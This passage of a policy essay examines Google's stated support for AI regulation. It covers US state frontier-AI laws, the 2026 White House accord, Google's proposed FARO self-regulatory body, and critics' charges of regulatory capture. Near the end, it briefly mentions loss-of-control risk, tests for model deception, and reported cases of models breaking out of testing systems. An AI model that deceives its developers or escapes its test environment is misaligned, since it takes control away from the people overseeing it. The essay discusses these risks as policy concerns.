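By 2026 the states had moved further ahead. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* judged a federal law unlikely in the near term and argued that California, New York and Illinois had in effect created a national standard. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the core of the state laws was also a model for a possible federal bill.

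Google put its own case more mildly in the June 2026 white paper, arguing that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, partly because it has access to intelligence. Google did not explicitly ask Congress to override the states this time. A federal lead could still leave the states some role, although a company that wants a single framework would presumably want that role to be small.

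### The state laws Google says it supported

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), New York deliberately matched California's rules, so both laws require developers to publish a framework for managing frontier risks and report safety incidents to the state. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier models.

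Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the main addition in SB 315 is independent audits of whether a company follows its own framework. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

| State law | Outcome | Outside audits | Google's position |
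|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes | Opposed |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | No | Had not endorsed it when Anthropic did |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, December 2025 | Dropped | Not named in the white paper |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Yes, every year | Not named in the white paper |

In the white paper, Google wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both fit that description. But Google gave no bill numbers or dates, so it is unclear whether it supported either bill before it became law, when its support could have affected the outcome.

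The public record on SB 53 is thin. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported "responsible regulation" but had not endorsed the bill outright. Google may have endorsed it later or supported it privately. In a September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic in support and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, in opposition. Three other groups would drop their opposition only if the legislature amended the bill.

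The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights named OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the Illinois bill and three trade groups as opponents, but did not give a position for Google. The bill's audits are very similar to the procedural audits that Google proposed eleven days before the governor signed the bill, so Google would have had little reason to object to them in principle. It may have preferred them in a federal law.

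Google has been much more specific about other legislation. On 11 June 2026 it endorsed eight proposals on jobs and training, and its list of supported bills includes the AI Workforce PREPARE Act from Senators Banks and Hassan. Google's YouTube also supports the NO FAKES Act, which would give people legal rights over AI copies of their voice or likeness. That bill would bind platforms, including YouTube, so Google's support extends beyond bills that spend money or collect data.

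### The September accord and the November pact

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for more oversight of frontier AI, and Hassabis backed its direction. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to "self-police". It describes little progress after that, with no new laws and no real enforcement by the start of December.

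On 30 November Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact. The pact's one principle is that humans must always control AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". In 2020 Pichai had already asked for something like the Paris climate accord for AI.

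Other labs were more specific that day. Amodei suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before each new step. Hassabis supported a principle that hardly anyone would reject, but governments would still have to decide what counts as control and who checks it. SB 1047 had offered one modest answer by requiring a developer to be able to shut down any copy of a model it still controlled.

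## How critics read the line, and the replies

The full line commits Google to two claims, that governments should have rules for AI and that those rules should be good. The second claim doesn't identify which rules would be bad, so Google can oppose every AI bill that comes to a vote as a bad one without contradicting itself. It could not consistently oppose every possible bill, because the first claim excludes having no rules at all.

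The line also doesn't indicate whether leaving AI unregulated is worse than regulating it badly. Legislators usually have to choose between an imperfect bill and no law for another year or more. Someone who worries more about having no regulation may prefer the imperfect bill, while someone who worries more about bad regulation may prefer to wait, and both can quote Google. The line leaves out the trade-off between safety regulation and faster progress, too. According to a Lawfare article that Google linked to in its 2026 white paper, 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress.

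The line is general, but not quite empty. It doesn't specify how to regulate AI, but Google has published several plans that do. Those plans would make it hard for Google to oppose a bill that filled a proven gap in the law, dealt only with outputs and left enforcement to existing agencies. Some of Google's explanations are as vague as the line, though. In its 2020 policy paper, Google called for rules that reduce risks "without unduly hindering innovation", and "unduly" is as open to dispute as "well".

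The white paper hints that Google would rather governments wait when they are in doubt about regulating everyday uses of AI. Google conceded that governments can regulate too late as well as too soon, and that both mistakes are harmful. But for everyday uses it also asked them to accept "a degree of uncertainty", so as to avoid rules that slow progress without solving real problems.

### A warning phrased as a call

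Tristan Greene was harsher the day after the op-ed. In The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020), he wrote that "Pichai's call for regulation is a warning against it". He noted that Pichai praised Google's work on cancer, weather and flights before discussing the government, and he likened Pichai's position to the White House's light-touch policy. He also objected to Pichai's closing remark that the biggest risk may be failing to improve billions of lives, arguing that endangering those lives would be worse.

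Google has since repeated that remark in firmer terms. In 2020 Pichai wrote that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so". In its March 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan, Google complained that AI policymaking had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Google then wrote in the white paper that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits". One might have expected more hedging by then, because by 2026 Google was worried enough about biological and cyber weapons to propose a new regulator.

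Someone can rank the risks this way and still want regulation. Most doctors think skipping vaccines is more dangerous than the side effects, but they still want a regulator to test vaccines. Google has also argued that rules would help people get AI's benefits. In 2020 it suggested that government involvement might increase public confidence in AI. Walker made a similar argument on the podcast, citing a survey of more than sixty countries in which Americans were the least optimistic about AI.

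The remark is weak, however, as a claim about the size of the risks. If a country adopts AI-designed drugs two years late, some people who might have lived will die, which is a serious loss, but the country can still adopt the drugs. Nobody can undo a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help. Google proposed FARO because it took such harms seriously, and the white paper contains no argument for ranking them below missed benefits.

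Other critics found a similar gap across the industry between general support for regulation and particular complaints about it. Fortune (2023) described a Senate meeting at which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked whether the government needed to regulate AI, and every technology executive present raised a hand. Industry leaders then warned that regulation would stifle innovation and weaken the United States against China. Neither raising a hand nor repeating Google's line commits a company to supporting any specific rule.

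Greene was right about the emphasis, but his conclusion goes too far. Google's early *Recommendations* called self-regulation vital but "not enough". In 2026 Google asked for federal rules that would ban gamified rewards in children's chatbots and require filters for sexual content. A company that only wanted to warn against regulation would not need to ask for those rules. Even in 2020, some sceptics saw some merit in the op-ed. Battelle Media's *Sundar Pichai in the FT* dismissed most of it as "pretty weak sauce" but singled out the sentence about not leaving AI to market forces.

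### Rules for other companies' products

Greene also thought Pichai wanted governments to regulate his competitors' AI and leave Google's alone. Greene's evidence was the two dangers Pichai chose to name, deepfakes and facial recognition. Google had no way to make money from deepfakes and did not sell facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft did. The San Francisco Chronicle's editorial board made the same point in GovTech's *Why Does Google Want Government to Regulate AI?*, saying Google might be "just fine" with the five-year ban on facial recognition in public spaces that the EU was considering.

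The Verge's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says there is 'no question' that AI needs…* made nearly the opposite complaint, that Pichai had not asked governments to stop rivals from selling facial recognition, which was odd if Google thought the technology was dangerous. That is accurate about the op-ed, but perhaps not about everything Pichai said that week. Greene's article linked to a story headlined "Sundar Pichai calls for moratorium on facial recognition", and a moratorium would have hurt Google's rivals more than Google.

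Google's reluctance was much older than the op-ed, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) recalled that in 2011 Google's chairman had singled out facial recognition as a technology the company was holding back from, for fear that people could use it "in a very bad way". A company that gives up a product on principle will want the law to hold its rivals to the same principle, but a company that just wants to hurt its rivals will want the same law. Google's restraint on facial recognition therefore can't show which motive it had.

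Self-driving cars are a better test because Alphabet was developing them. Pichai wrote that they would need new rules, so he was asking for rules on Alphabet's own products as well as other companies'.

A version of the charge that fits 2026 better is that Google often asks for rules it already follows. It wanted Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", Google's own system, and it wanted every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, as Google DeepMind already does. Such rules would change little at Google, though they could improve the conduct of companies that lag behind. Google would also accept other common watermarking standards.

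### Rules on the industry's terms

In an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post argued that technology executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". She said that after years of public anger, they had accepted that regulation was coming and were trying to get rules they could tolerate. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, had called for several kinds of regulation as an alternative to breaking up Facebook.

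Emil Protalinski of VentureBeat noted that week that Google had spent about $150 million on lobbying in the United States over a decade, more than any other technology company. He also thought it telling that Pichai had praised the GDPR, since many privacy advocates believed the law had helped Google and Facebook. He doubted that governments could regulate something as broad as AI effectively, but he was almost certain they would create barriers to entry. The Adam Smith Institute's *Now gosh, yes, this does surprise, doesn't it?* similarly accused Dorothy Chou, DeepMind's head of public affairs, of wanting the law to "hobble" an incumbent's new competitors.

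These are charges of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to suit itself. Critics use the term to complain either that the rules will be too weak to restrain the big companies or that they will be too expensive for small ones. A law could have both faults, but fixing one tends to worsen the other, because tougher rules usually cost more to follow.

Google opposed SB 1047, although the bill contained the kind of expensive rules Google might be expected to support if it mainly wanted to keep newcomers away from the frontier. The lobbying figure shows that Google had the means to shape the law, but it doesn't show what Google asked for. Almost any fixed cost is easier for large companies to bear, so a law that favours them may still be worth having.

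The complaint about small firms came up again at the end of November 2026, this time against Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses were building. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

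Sacks had been friendlier to the idea behind FARO. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported in July that Sacks saw merit in a body modelled on FINRA and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. FARO would also not cover most small firms at first. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, noted that only a handful of models on the market exceeded Google's suggested computing threshold. But Google wants to replace that threshold with a test of capabilities, which could cover more small developers as their models improve.

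### The dispute over FARO

Most critics of FARO say it would be too weak. Kahn's objections were to Hassabis's version of the plan, but they also apply to Google's, because both use FINRA as a model. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerages that fund it. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

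Kahn also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Kahn doubted that FINRA was the best model but thought it might be the closest thing to AI regulation that the Trump administration would accept.

Industry funding worries even people who like the general design. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared it to companies paying credit-rating agencies to rate them, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They opposed using AI companies' money to write the standards, but accepted industry funding for shared testing tools. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) accepted a narrow role for self-regulatory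 bodies but opposed letting them replace public oversight.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has made related arguments at the Brookings Institution. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* concerns how to get AI labs to make decisions in the public interest. In October, Wheeler objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the White House accord left companies free to define their own oversight. Yet Wheeler and Levin had proposed a supervised process for developing standards, with continuing checks on compliance, in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). FARO could fit that proposal if its supervisor were strong enough, so the disagreement may be more about who can overrule industry than about whether industry helps write the standards.

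Supporters reply that a supervised body is different from voluntary self-regulation. In the model Thomas described, membership is compulsory, the rules have the force of law, and a government agency can veto or direct what the body does. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* added that such a body could use members' fees to hire evaluators and could update its tests quickly, while the government kept the final say on what was binding. These are good replies to the claim that all self-regulation is voluntary, but they help Google's proposal only if FARO would have those powers, and the white paper is vague about several of them.

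On the podcast with Walker, Frazier raised two opposite worries. FARO might be another attempt by big tech to protect itself with a "regulatory moat", or closer government supervision might gradually turn FARO into a slow bureaucracy. Walker called these the right questions and said the designers should learn from similar organisations about boards and incentives. He then said he saw the core of the plan as having leading experts keep the standards up to date. But many of those experts work for the companies that would benefit from a moat, so expertise alone can't resolve that worry.

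Frazier also asked whether a body run by today's labs and their former employees might lock in today's methods. Regulating outputs, as Walker suggested, would leave room for a newcomer with an unusual technique, but incumbents could still choose standards that suited them. Walker said that how much perfection to demand of AI models is a matter of "democratic value choices", which is a good reason not to leave the decision to an industry-funded board.

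Critics and supporters largely agree on what would make capture less likely. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, wanted a public-interest majority on the board. Thomas in effect wanted the same, noting that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas also thought the supervising agency should set the membership threshold, because incumbents would otherwise set it to favor themselves.

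| Safeguard | Who proposed it | Google's white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority on the board | Gondwe; Thomas | A mix of independent and industry directors, with no majority specified |
| Funding that companies cannot use as leverage | Gondwe: required by law and independently administered; Thomas: a levy on computing providers | Industry funding, with no mechanism specified |
| Public summaries of audits | Gondwe | Confidential reports to FARO |
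| Limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies | Gondwe | Not mentioned |
| Power for the agency to write a rule if the body fails to | Thomas | An "ultimate veto" |

All of these safeguards are compatible with Google's plan, and Google may have left them out of a short paper because it expected Congress to settle them. But they determine who controls the body, and the paper was detailed enough to say that the body's board should weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race".

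The Cato Institute (2026) argued that a private regulator needs firm government control to bind unwilling companies lawfully, but that such control brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Google's case for FARO depends heavily on speed, and answering the charge of capture with more supervision would mean giving up some of that speed.

### Who decides which harms count

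In the white paper, Google treats cyberattacks and weapons as exceptional harms that justify a new institution, and leaves most others to existing law. Gondwe, a journalism professor at the University of Alabama, made the broader objection that by dividing harms this way, Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Existing law usually depends on finding a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible, but some harms build up gradually across many decisions and companies.

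One of Gondwe's examples was a local newspaper that loses website visitors and advertising income because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, though nobody has clearly copied an article. Google's output-based test for copyright would miss this harm. Gondwe also worried that other countries might come to rely on FARO's approvals, even though FARO would give little attention to problems such as models that work badly in local languages.

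Google can answer that any law has to classify harms, and that putting jobs, children's safety and privacy under different rules does not mean ignoring them. The white paper covers all three. But it does not list competition between technology companies among its policy areas, and Google has a great deal at stake there. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argued that the United States had never properly regulated the markets AI now depends on, including search, browsers, app stores and cloud computing. Google is large in all four. If they are right, the existing law that AI rules would build on has gaps. They wanted Congress to set up a new expert agency.

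Google's proposed test for frontier models covers cyberattacks and weapons but omits another extreme risk, loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Hassabis did want tests for deception. When Frazier asked about recent cases of models breaking out of testing systems, Walker returned to weapons and cyber risks. A model that was good at escaping would probably be good at hacking too, so FARO might still catch it, though largely by chance.

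Gondwe's reading is harder to dismiss than the other three because it does not depend on Google's motives. A sincere company can still focus on the harms it knows best, or the ones that would cost it least to fix. Gondwe wanted legislators to ask whose experiences Google had left out, not to reject the plan because it came from Google.

### Telling caution from delay

Google's opposition to a bill proves little by itself, because a company might oppose a bill either because it is bad or to delay regulation. How Google responds once its objections are met is more informative. For example, it might object that a duty is premature because nobody has agreed on standards, as Walker argued about frontier models. If Google is being cautious, it will say what an adequate standard would look like, help write one, and accept the duty once the standard exists. If it is delaying, it will probably find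 a new objection. The white paper makes substantive audits depend on standards being developed, but it sets no date and offers no fallback if they never are.

Hassabis hopes to have his standards body running by the end of 2026, and he told Axios in July that the "noises" from the administration were very positive. The date is useful evidence because outsiders can check whether it is met. Missing it won't alone count against Google, since Google can't pass laws. But Google could submit its models to outside testers in the meantime and publish the results.

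Google's support for regulation would be better evidence of sincerity if it backed a particular binding bill before the vote, and the bill required something Google doesn't already do. Its private letters and suggested amendments would be more revealing than its blog posts. If Google proposed an amendment that fixed a defect but kept the duty, that would suggest caution. Proposing to remove the penalty or push back the start date without giving a reason would suggest that Google was trying to delay the law.

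Thomas's fallback rule would make a good test of this kind. The supervising agency could ask the industry body for a standard, with a deadline set by law, and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. A company that wants no rule would gain nothing by waiting, while one that only wants time to get the rule right would risk a clumsier rule from the government.
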